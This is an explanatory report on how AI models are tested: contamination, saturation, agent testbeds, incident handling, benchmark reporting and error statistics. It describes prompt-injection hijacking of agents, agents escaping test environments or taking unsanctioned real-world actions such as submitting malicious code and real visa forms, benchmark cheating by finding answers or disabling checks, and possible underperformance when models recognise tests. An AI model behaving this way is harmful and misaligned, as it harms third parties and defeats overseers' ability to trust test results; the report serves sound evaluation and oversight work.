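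NIST also repeated its 2013 test exactly, using a gallery of 1.6 million people. The best algorithm from 2013 had left the right person out of its top 20 candidates in 2.9% of searches. The best from 2018 did so in 0.15%, about a twentieth as often. On a stricter measure, which allowed a false match in only one search per thousand, the miss rate fell from 9.7% to 1.6%. If NIST had used new photographs, the lower miss rates might have reflected easier pictures rather than better software.

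NIST (2018) told users that they would need to update their technology. It also warned them to choose carefully, because error rates in some scenarios ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, depending on the product. NIST credits its tests with encouraging improvement. A public ranking probably does make companies compete harder, but the large improvement between 2013 and 2018 came from deep convolutional neural networks, a new technique that researchers would have developed without NIST. The clearer benefit of the tests was that buyers could see which products had improved.

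The stored photographs also let NIST answer questions it hadn't planned for. It compared error rates across demographic groups for nearly 200 algorithms. During the covid pandemic, it drew masks digitally onto existing photographs and measured how accurately the software matched the masked faces.

The tests continue under a new name, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported two new entrants in March 2026. The tests also need upkeep, and NIST had to pause them in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

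This is a good precedent, but it would be harder to follow with advanced AI. Face recognition companies could send their software to NIST, so the test photographs never had to leave NIST. The developer of a leading AI model may refuse to hand over its weights, and running a model of that size takes a lot of specialised hardware. If NIST instead sends its questions to the company's servers, the company could in principle keep a copy.

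A face recognition company wants the highest score it can get because a good ranking helps it sell, so NIST could trust it to submit its best work. But a developer that needs a licence would want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so a licensing authority couldn't trust it to do the same.

### How test sets wear out

Contamination happens when test items get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes benchmark questions and discussions of the answers. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains that AITE keeps its datasets from developers to avoid such inflated scores.

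A developer can tune its product to a hidden test without reading a single item if it can submit dozens of slightly different systems and see every score. NIST makes this much slower in its main face recognition tests by limiting each participant to one submission every four months. Some test data are also only partly hidden. One dataset in NIST's 2018 face tests came from the internet, and NIST acknowledged that it was "not truly sequestered", although developers did not know which images it contained.

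A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between strong models. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, because models can become good enough to answer them.

Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of many academic subjects, gives a rough idea of how quickly tests saturate. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, a gain of about three points a month. At that rate, the best score will pass 80% in January 2027, two years after the test came out. Progress is often slower at the start and end, but fitting an S-shaped curve to the same two scores gives almost the same date. The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, since any large set of expert questions contains some wrong or disputed answers.

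An institute should therefore expect to replace a test like this about every two years. If a new test takes a year to write and check, work on it has to start within a year of the previous one's release.

This is an estimate from two scores on one test. The comparison probably exaggerates the speed of progress, because the earlier score was achieved without tools and the exam's makers had selected questions that the models of the time got wrong. But progress from here may be faster than it was in 2025.

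Saturation matters less for some purposes than for others. Suppose a law requires a closer inspection of any model that scores above 60% on a test. If every new model scores 95%, officials can still use the test to identify models that require inspection, but they would need harder questions to determine which of those models is the most worrying.

NIST takes a different approach in its GenAI programme, where some participants build systems that generate text or images and others build systems that try to detect them. The test material changes as the generators improve, so it shouldn't go stale in the same way. But results from different years are hard to compare, because if detectors do worse next year, they may have got worse or the fakes may have got better. The face recognition team could measure progress over five years only because its old test had stayed the same, so an institute probably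 needs both fixed and changing tests.

### Simulated environments for agents

To find out what an agent would do with somebody's email account, testers need a testbed rather than a list of questions. A testbed is a working imitation of the software the agent would use, with a way to record what the agent does.

One use of shared test environments is to test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's work. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes experiments from January 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, a public testbed from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo has four simulated settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets an ordinary task and comes across a malicious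 instruction while doing it. The testers count the hijacking as successful if the agent carries out the malicious task.

The staff tested an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks to develop them. On office tasks the testers had held back, the new attacks succeeded in 81% of cases. They also worked in the other three settings. Repeated attempts raised the average success rate on five malicious tasks from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

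Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the experiment shows a third way a test can become unreliable. The old attacks had stopped working on the new model, which made it look much safer than it was, so security testbeds need new attacks as well as new tasks.

By March 2026 CAISI had built a replica of Google's office software from scratch. NIST reported that CAISI used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. These files are useful because agents in real use have to search through old emails and irrelevant documents, and because an almost empty inbox might reveal that the situation is a test. Testers can also reset the replica to the same starting point for each agent, and no real person's mail is at risk.

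CAISI also built a system that automatically searches for attacks and measures how much effort it takes to find one that works. Effort is a sensible measure because it doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as a success rate. For example, attackers who keep trying might always manage to hijack either of two models, but need ten attempts for one and ten thousand for the other.

### When the test itself causes harm

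A simulated office protects the outside world only if the agent stays inside it. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. PYMNTS reported that the incident renewed scrutiny of how companies evaluate AI, just as NIST was launching AITE.

A government test also went wrong in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. The activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff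 stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. A human attacker would have the internet, and a test without it could underestimate what a model can do. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision soon enough. It now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

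*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to submit 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them.

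Faulty test setups contributed to both the British and the Anthropic incidents. In some of the British runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed, but checking that a task works and has a legitimate solution is still a safety measure as well as a way to make scoring fair.

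NIST had begun work on AI incidents before July. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm that results from their misuse or malfunction. On 16 October NIST's testing centre, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups them into five stages:

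| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; stop the unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

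Under the first practice, an agent should have only the access its task requires. Its network traffic should go through a monitored gateway, and staff need a fast way to shut it down. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and should test their controls before relying on them.

The October document also defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. Unlike the malfunction category from May, this definition doesn't require harm. There is a separate term for near-misses, which is sensible because they can reveal a weakness before it does damage. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction counts as instructed, so a hijacking is not by itself a control incident.

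These distinctions matter if governments want to compare laboratories, because one could report more incidents than another simply by counting differently. The three agencies left work on severity scores for later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to the agency's general incident guidelines among its next tasks. Reporting may become less voluntary than the other practices. According to Hoefer, a White House task force has said developers must disclose incidents immediately and has asked a senior defence official to design the process.

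### Secret tests and open scrutiny

Secrecy protects a test from contamination, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, so a wrong answer in a secret test could go unnoticed for years. The American centre's staff found and fixed bugs in AgentDojo because its makers had published it, and then released the improved version.

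The problem becomes more serious when a test has legal force. A company that loses a licence because of a score will want to see the questions, and a court may well agree. But if the company sees questions that are still in use, it can train its next model on them. The Massachusetts breath-test scandal was about concealed records of failed calibrations. An institute that keeps its questions secret should therefore at least keep full records of how it checked them, and be ready to disclose those records.

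Much of a test can be public even when its questions are not. AITE publishes how people labelled the videos in its public safety test and how it calculates the score. Anyone can therefore object to NIST's decision to treat a false alarm as 20 times worse than a missed event without seeing the videos. Outsiders can't check whether the labels are right, but independent reviewers could do that by inspecting a random sample under a confidentiality agreement.

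The institute could also publish old questions when it replaces a test. If saturation makes a test obsolete in about two years anyway, the institute would lose little by doing so, and researchers could check earlier results. It would have to withhold the hazardous questions, and it should keep some of the others secret so that it can repeat the test later, as NIST did with the 2013 face test.

Software may reduce the risk of leaks. NIST announced that CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse data without handing over a copy. In principle, similar methods could let a company run its model on an institute's questions without either side seeing what the other wants to protect. Someone would still have to check that the questions were good.

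## Carrying out and reporting a test

Two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and get different scores, because each makes dozens of choices about how to run the test. Others can repeat a laboratory's test only if it recorded those choices.

The main American guidance, NIST AI 800-2, is still a draft. It covers automated evaluations, which software runs and grades. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it in January 2026 and described its three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, but NIST had not listed a final version by early December. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July, gives independent evaluators more detail on elicitation.

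In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with public weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

The evaluation was part of a series. In 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. CAISI has since tested models from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai.

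### The objective and the choice of tests

The network advises testers to decide why they are running a test, define what they want to measure, and only then look for benchmarks. The record should include the purpose, the definition and anything it leaves out, the exact version of each benchmark, and the reason for choosing it.

To measure how far V4 Pro was behind the best American models, CAISI chose nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers should not have seen the questions in two of the benchmarks. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in a different programming language. The other was a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

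CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, an important precaution for an American agency grading a Chinese competitor.

*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations, argues that the highest-stakes decisions come at this first stage. NFHA studied whether language models steered home buyers towards different areas by race. Existing benchmarks weren't designed to detect that kind of discrimination, so even a perfectly run test could have missed it.

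### The model and its settings

The name of a model isn't enough to identify what a laboratory tested. These are the main settings that CAISI reported for V4 Pro:

| Setting | Why it matters | CAISI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Providers can run the same model with different limits or at lower precision | CAISI, on cloud servers |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | They control how random the model's answers are | DeepSeek's recommendations |
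| Reasoning effort | More reasoning usually raises both the score and the cost | Maximum |
| Agent software | It gives the model tools and feeds the results back | The standard "ReAct" agent in Inspect, a British testing program |
| Token budget | It limits how much text an agent can read and write | 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and the cyber test, 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified |

A model can give different answers to the same question with identical settings. The network warns that this happens even at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness, because of how providers batch requests.

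CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, much as a food laboratory checks itself against NIST's reference peanut butter. The check covered only question answering, so it couldn't show that the agent software worked well with V4 Pro. Two of V4 Pro's three largest shortfalls against Claude Opus 4.6, an American model from February 2026, were on agent tasks.

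CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fuller account of another test. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. To measure the capabilities of some American models, CAISI used versions without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. It tested those models' safeguards on the versions available to the public. Another laboratory can download GLM-5.2 and repeat its capability tests, but would need the American companies' cooperation to repeat the capability tests of their models.

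### Elicitation

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that fails a task a hundred times might still succeed with a better prompt or another tool, and more failures can never quite rule this out. Confidence in a low score should therefore depend on how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and give its confidence. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. The best and worst of the five models CAISI compared were less than four percentage points apart on each of the three maths tests, so changing the prompt could have moved a model from the top to the bottom.

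An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores than other testers on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and thinks the likely causes are differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports from the NIST draft that internet access is an especially consequential choice. If a model has internet access, the test may be measuring how well it looks up answers. NIST cites earlier research in which performance fell by about 15% when models lost access to a site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

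**Attempts.** Testers often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model may succeed at one task every time and fail at another every time. In the American centre's hijacking experiments, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been practically 100%. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of extra attempts, because they can't calculate it from the success rate for a single attempt.

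**Token budget.** Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI counts them with this formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input is usually much larger than unique input because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step. Suppose an agent writes 400,000 tokens and reads 1 million unique tokens, but its total input is 15 million. It has used 930,000 weighted tokens, and would soon have to stop if its budget were 1 million.

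At the prices DeepSeek charged, a budget of a million weighted tokens would cost at most about $7 per attempt, assuming the lower rate for repeated text. Someone trying to break into a power company could easily spend a thousand times as much. The network cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks. CAISI's fixed budget is reasonable for comparing models on equal terms, but the resulting score is weak evidence of the most V4 Pro could do for a determined attacker. A licensing test should report scores at several budgets so officials can see whether the score was still rising at the largest one.

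The network also warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the same tasks that produce the final score, because the adjustments may suit only those tasks. It suggests a few tasks for early experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. The tester should keep a record of every configuration, including the ones it rejected. This protection has a price. CAISI's cyber benchmark has 285 tasks, so the final score would come from only about 57 to 85 of them, which would roughly double the statistical error. (The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark doesn't need so much tuning data.)

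### Running the test and catching cheats

Testers should start with a small run, fix whatever breaks and then run the full test. They should record the version of the testing code and keep a complete transcript of each attempt, including the model's messages, its use of tools and the responses it got. Failed attempts are particularly worth reading because the model may have misunderstood the instructions, refused the task or put a correct answer in the wrong format.

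The grader is often another language model, which needs checking too. The network recommends comparing a sample of its grades with human judgements. In its housing study, NFHA checked by hand and found made-up answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed. It also warned that a company can withdraw the grading model, which would make the test impossible to repeat exactly. Testers should record which model did the grading and decide in advance how they would replace it.

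Transcripts can also show that an agent got a good score without doing the task. In a December 2025 study, NIST described two ways this happens. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't be able to look. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the scoring. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, for example, GPT-5 found a published solution online and submitted the answer. On coding benchmarks, agents looked up newer versions of the software that already contained the fix, turned off checks, or wrote code that worked only for the tests.

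NIST counts these as cheating even if the instructions didn't forbid them, and doesn't try to judge whether the model knew they were cheating. CAISI found that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of Cybench transcripts and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts. Of the four Cybench cases, three came from GPT-5 and one from OpenAI's o3.

The UK AI Security Institute got much higher figures in 2026. It gave hacking tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. But the two institutes counted different things. As CyberScoop reported, the British definition covers any forbidden or out-of-scope action that an agent takes as a shortcut, whether or not it works. CAISI's figures include only successful answers that resulted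 from cheating, so the difference between 0.3% and 14.1% doesn't show that cheating became nearly 50 times as common.

Better models may well cheat more. NIST cites an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular caught a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, cheating.

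CAISI uses other language models to search for cheating, since its staff can't read every transcript. According to NIST, each reviewing model receives the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. It then flags any suspicious behaviour and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. In the published results, CAISI counted cases in which the reviewers' average confidence was at least 5. That cut-off is another choice to record, because a lower one would catch more cheating but also wrongly flag more runs.

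Marking a cheat as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is. If an agent copied the answer from the internet, the test did not show whether it could have broken into the system by itself. It is safer to close the loophole and run the task again.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the task suggests it is being tested. It might be more cautious in a test of refusals than it would be with a real user. In a test of dangerous abilities, it might do less than its best, which is the worse error for licensing because a dangerous model could pass.

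Some models write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. The network asks evaluators to report such remarks alongside the score and discuss how they might affect it. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and the network describes measuring this unstated recognition as an open research problem.

Testers can partly check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running two versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. A difference in behaviour would be good evidence that the signs affect the model. No difference would be less reassuring, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. For now, testers can't reliably measure this source of error, so a low score on a dangerous-capability test needs support from other evidence.

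### Averages and consistency

An average score doesn't show whether a model would succeed at the same task twice. Imagine two agents that each average 70% on ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same seven and never solves the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance on every task, every time. After five attempts at each task, their results would look very different:

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
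|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 70% | About 17% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70% | More than 99% |

A hospital would probably prefer Agent A because its staff could learn which tasks to keep away from it. But Agent B would be more useful to a criminal who can try again after each failure. Inconsistency makes a model worse as a product but not necessarily safer, so a test of dangerous abilities should report the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts as well as the average success rate.

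Researchers at Princeton measured this problem in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using twelve measures of reliability and more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) groups the measures under four headings:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and with similar resources, when it repeats a task.
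- **Robustness:** whether it copes with rewordings, changes in its surroundings and technical faults.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks set limits, and how much harm results.

The researchers ran each task five times and also varied the wording and conditions. Agents often handled technical faults well but failed when someone phrased the same request differently. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail. Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly.

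The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. They also found that mistakes in an answer key can make an agent look less reliable than it is. An agent that confidently gives a correct answer appears overconfident if the key is wrong. When they removed known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. The models tested are now at least a year old, so the study is better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable current models are.

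The Princeton group wants NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The NIST draft discusses the number of trials, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. For tests that support licensing, the group has the better argument, since one run can't distinguish Agent A from Agent B.

### The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro

These are the scores that CAISI published for V4 Pro and two of the American models it used for comparison:

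| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
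| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined capability score | All five | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with item response theory, which researchers have also used on biology benchmarks. In CAISI's version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between a model's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, δ:

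P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI estimated the eight-month lag by comparing these scores with the release dates of earlier models.

V4 Pro matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests, where most scores are close to the maximum. It scored 14 to 17 points lower than Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek's own report had not included. DeepSeek may have trained or tuned its model on material close to the familiar public tests, or the three tests may be harder or measure skills that V4 Pro lacks. Two of the three had restricted questions, but those two also differ from the other tests in subject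 and difficulty, so the scores aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

The eight-month estimate is less certain than it might appear from the table. V4 Pro took only one test each in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, yet each of those fields counted as much as mathematics. CAISI also tested it on only some of the cybersecurity tasks and used the statistical model to estimate the remaining results. The method places every model on a single scale of ability, which poorly describes a model that beats a rival at mathematics but loses badly at hacking. The Princeton criticism of the NIST draft also applies here, because CAISI reported V4 Pro's average success rate but not its consistency.

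A change of benchmarks can also look like a change in the models. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. The Chinese models appeared to have caught up by two months since April, but some of that progress may have come from CAISI's choice of benchmarks. It no longer listed ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, and had added a new cyber test. On cyber skills alone, Britain's AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading models on short tasks and seven months behind on longer attacks. Officials can easily understand a gap given in months, but it means little unless the tester also specifies the tasks.

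CAISI reported enough for another laboratory to repeat much of the V4 Pro evaluation. The weights and most of the benchmarks are public, and CAISI named the agent software, the budgets and the source of its settings. By July it was also reporting standard errors for nearly every benchmark score, which it hadn't done for V4 Pro.

Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, because CAISI keeps the tasks private. Both NIST and the Princeton researchers favour sharing transcripts so that others can check how agents got their scores, but PortBench transcripts would reveal the tasks. CAISI could instead let an independent reviewer read the transcripts in confidence. This review would matter more if a licence depended on the result, because a company that lost its licence would want someone other than CAISI to have checked that the agent software worked with its model. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI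 800-2* (2026) points out that the NIST draft doesn't address the use of test results in licensing.

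## Calculating the uncertainty of a test result

In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 had solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond, plus or minus 2.9 points. The 2.9 is a standard error, roughly the typical gap between a measured average and the true average when chance is the only source of error. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 34% to 45%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average.

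But a tester might want to estimate either GLM-5.2's success rate on those 285 tasks or its success rate on hacking tasks of that kind in general. The same results give a different margin of error for each.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the two values benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the larger population of similar questions that could have been in the test.

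Benchmark accuracy is sometimes enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is for people to learn those particular answers. Similarly, a government might want to know whether a model can exploit one particular flaw in a widely used router. But a regulator concerned about cyberattacks in general needs generalized accuracy, because it has little interest in the 285 practice puzzles themselves.

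The best simple estimate of both is the same plain average. Only the uncertainty differs.

### Where the formulas come from

Suppose a test has n questions, the model makes K independent attempts at each, and pᵢ is the model's true success rate on question i. The score is the fraction of all nK attempts that succeed.

1. A single attempt at question i counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its variance, a measure of spread, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is largest when the model succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.
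2. Averaging K attempts at the question divides that variance by K.
3. Averaging the n questions means adding up their variances and dividing by n², which is the same as taking the mean variance and dividing by n.

For benchmark accuracy there is nothing else to include, so

SE² (benchmark) = [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / nK

For generalized accuracy, the questions are themselves a random draw, and another draw might have been easier or harder. The average of n randomly drawn success rates has a variance of Var(pᵢ)/n, where Var(pᵢ) is how much the success rates vary from question to question. Adding this gives

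SE² (generalized) = [mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / nK + Var(pᵢ)/n

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this decomposition to language models, and *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derived an equivalent formula. Testers never know the true success rates, but they can still estimate the generalized standard error. They average the results of each question's attempts, divide the variance of those n averages by n and take the square root.

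### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts each of 200 questions five times. Its average success rate is 0.60, and the variance between questions is 0.10.

The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the mean of pᵢ minus the mean of pᵢ². The mean of pᵢ² equals the variance of pᵢ plus the square of its mean, or 0.10 + 0.36 = 0.46. So the within-question term is 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14.

- **Benchmark accuracy:** 0.14/1,000 = 0.00014. The square root is 0.012, so the standard error is about 1.2 points and the 95% interval is 60% ± 2.3 points.
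- **Generalized accuracy:** 0.00014 + 0.10/200 = 0.00064. The square root is 0.025, so the standard error is about 2.5 points and the interval is 60% ± 5.0 points.

A tester who reports ±2.3 while making a claim about questions of this kind has therefore understated the uncertainty by more than half. Running the model more often on the same questions makes this mistake worse, because the benchmark interval keeps shrinking while the generalized one hardly moves:

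| Questions | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Benchmark interval | Generalized interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±5.2 | ±6.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±5.0 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | ±0.7 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.3 | ±3.0 |

The number of attempts, K, appears only in the first term of the generalized formula, so more attempts cannot reduce the second term. With 200 questions, the second term alone gives an uncertainty of ±4.4 points. A total of 1,000 attempts spread over 1,000 questions gives a smaller uncertainty than 10,000 attempts spread over 200 questions.

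Zhang and colleagues measured how the number of answers per question affects the standard error on MuSR, a set of 756 reasoning problems. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an older open model, the standard error fell from 1.8 points with one answer per question to 1.4 points with 50.

Good questions are expensive, which gives testers a reason to prefer extra attempts at each question over extra questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite an estimate of about $2 million for labelling the 510 contracts in one legal benchmark. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero, which would reduce the need for repeated attempts by making its answers barely vary. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12. Setting the temperature to zero could turn every question into a certain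 success or a certain failure, which would raise that variance to 1/4. The variance within questions, which more attempts could have reduced, would become variance between questions, which they can't reduce.

### Comparing two models

Extra attempts are more useful when the tester is comparing two models on the same questions. If the same questions are hard for both models, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the chance variation from the choice of questions cancels out in the comparison. The tester therefore subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error of the differences.

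Suppose a second model averages 65% on the 200-question test, also with a variance between questions of 0.10. For benchmark accuracy, the margin of error on its 5-point lead is about ±3.2 points, so it is clearly better on these questions. For generalized accuracy, the margin depends on how closely the two models' success rates are correlated across questions. At a correlation of 0.5, the margin is ±5.4 points and the lead could be due to chance. At 0.8, the margin falls to ±4.2 points, which is smaller than the lead. A tester who ignored the pairing would get ±7.0 points in both cases.

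Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, when results were paired by question, variation in a model's answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, pairing the results and averaging repeated attempts reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

CAISI's published table gives a separate standard error for each model, which isn't enough to calculate a paired margin of error for the difference between two models. The table's figures give Claude Opus 4.8 a 9.1-point lead over GLM-5.2 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, with an unpaired margin of ±8.2 points. Comparing the two models task by task would probably give a smaller margin.

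### Small tests, pooled attempts and related questions

The usual shortcut for a standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score. With one attempt per question, it is a sound estimate for generalized accuracy because the within-question and between-question terms always add up to s(1 − s) (in the worked example, 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.60 × 0.40). CAISI's figure of 2.9 points for GLM-5.2 matches this formula for a score of 39.3% on 285 tasks. For benchmark accuracy, the shortcut makes the interval too wide.

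The standard error can be too small if testers calculate it using the number of attempts instead of the number of questions. CAISI reported a score of 97.1 ± 1.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 mathematics problems. Those figures match seven attempts at each problem, with six failures among the 210 attempts, and a standard error that treats every attempt as a separate question. Miller warns against this kind of pooling. If the six failures were on different problems, a standard error calculated from the average score on each problem would be about 1.1 points, and pooling would do no harm. If they were all on one problem, it would be about 2.9 points.

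On the same test, GPT-5.5 scored 100.0 ± 0.0. The formula gives an uncertainty of zero for any perfect score, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 can't fail a problem of this kind. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that works better for small tests and extreme scores. If the 30 problems count as 30 successes, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

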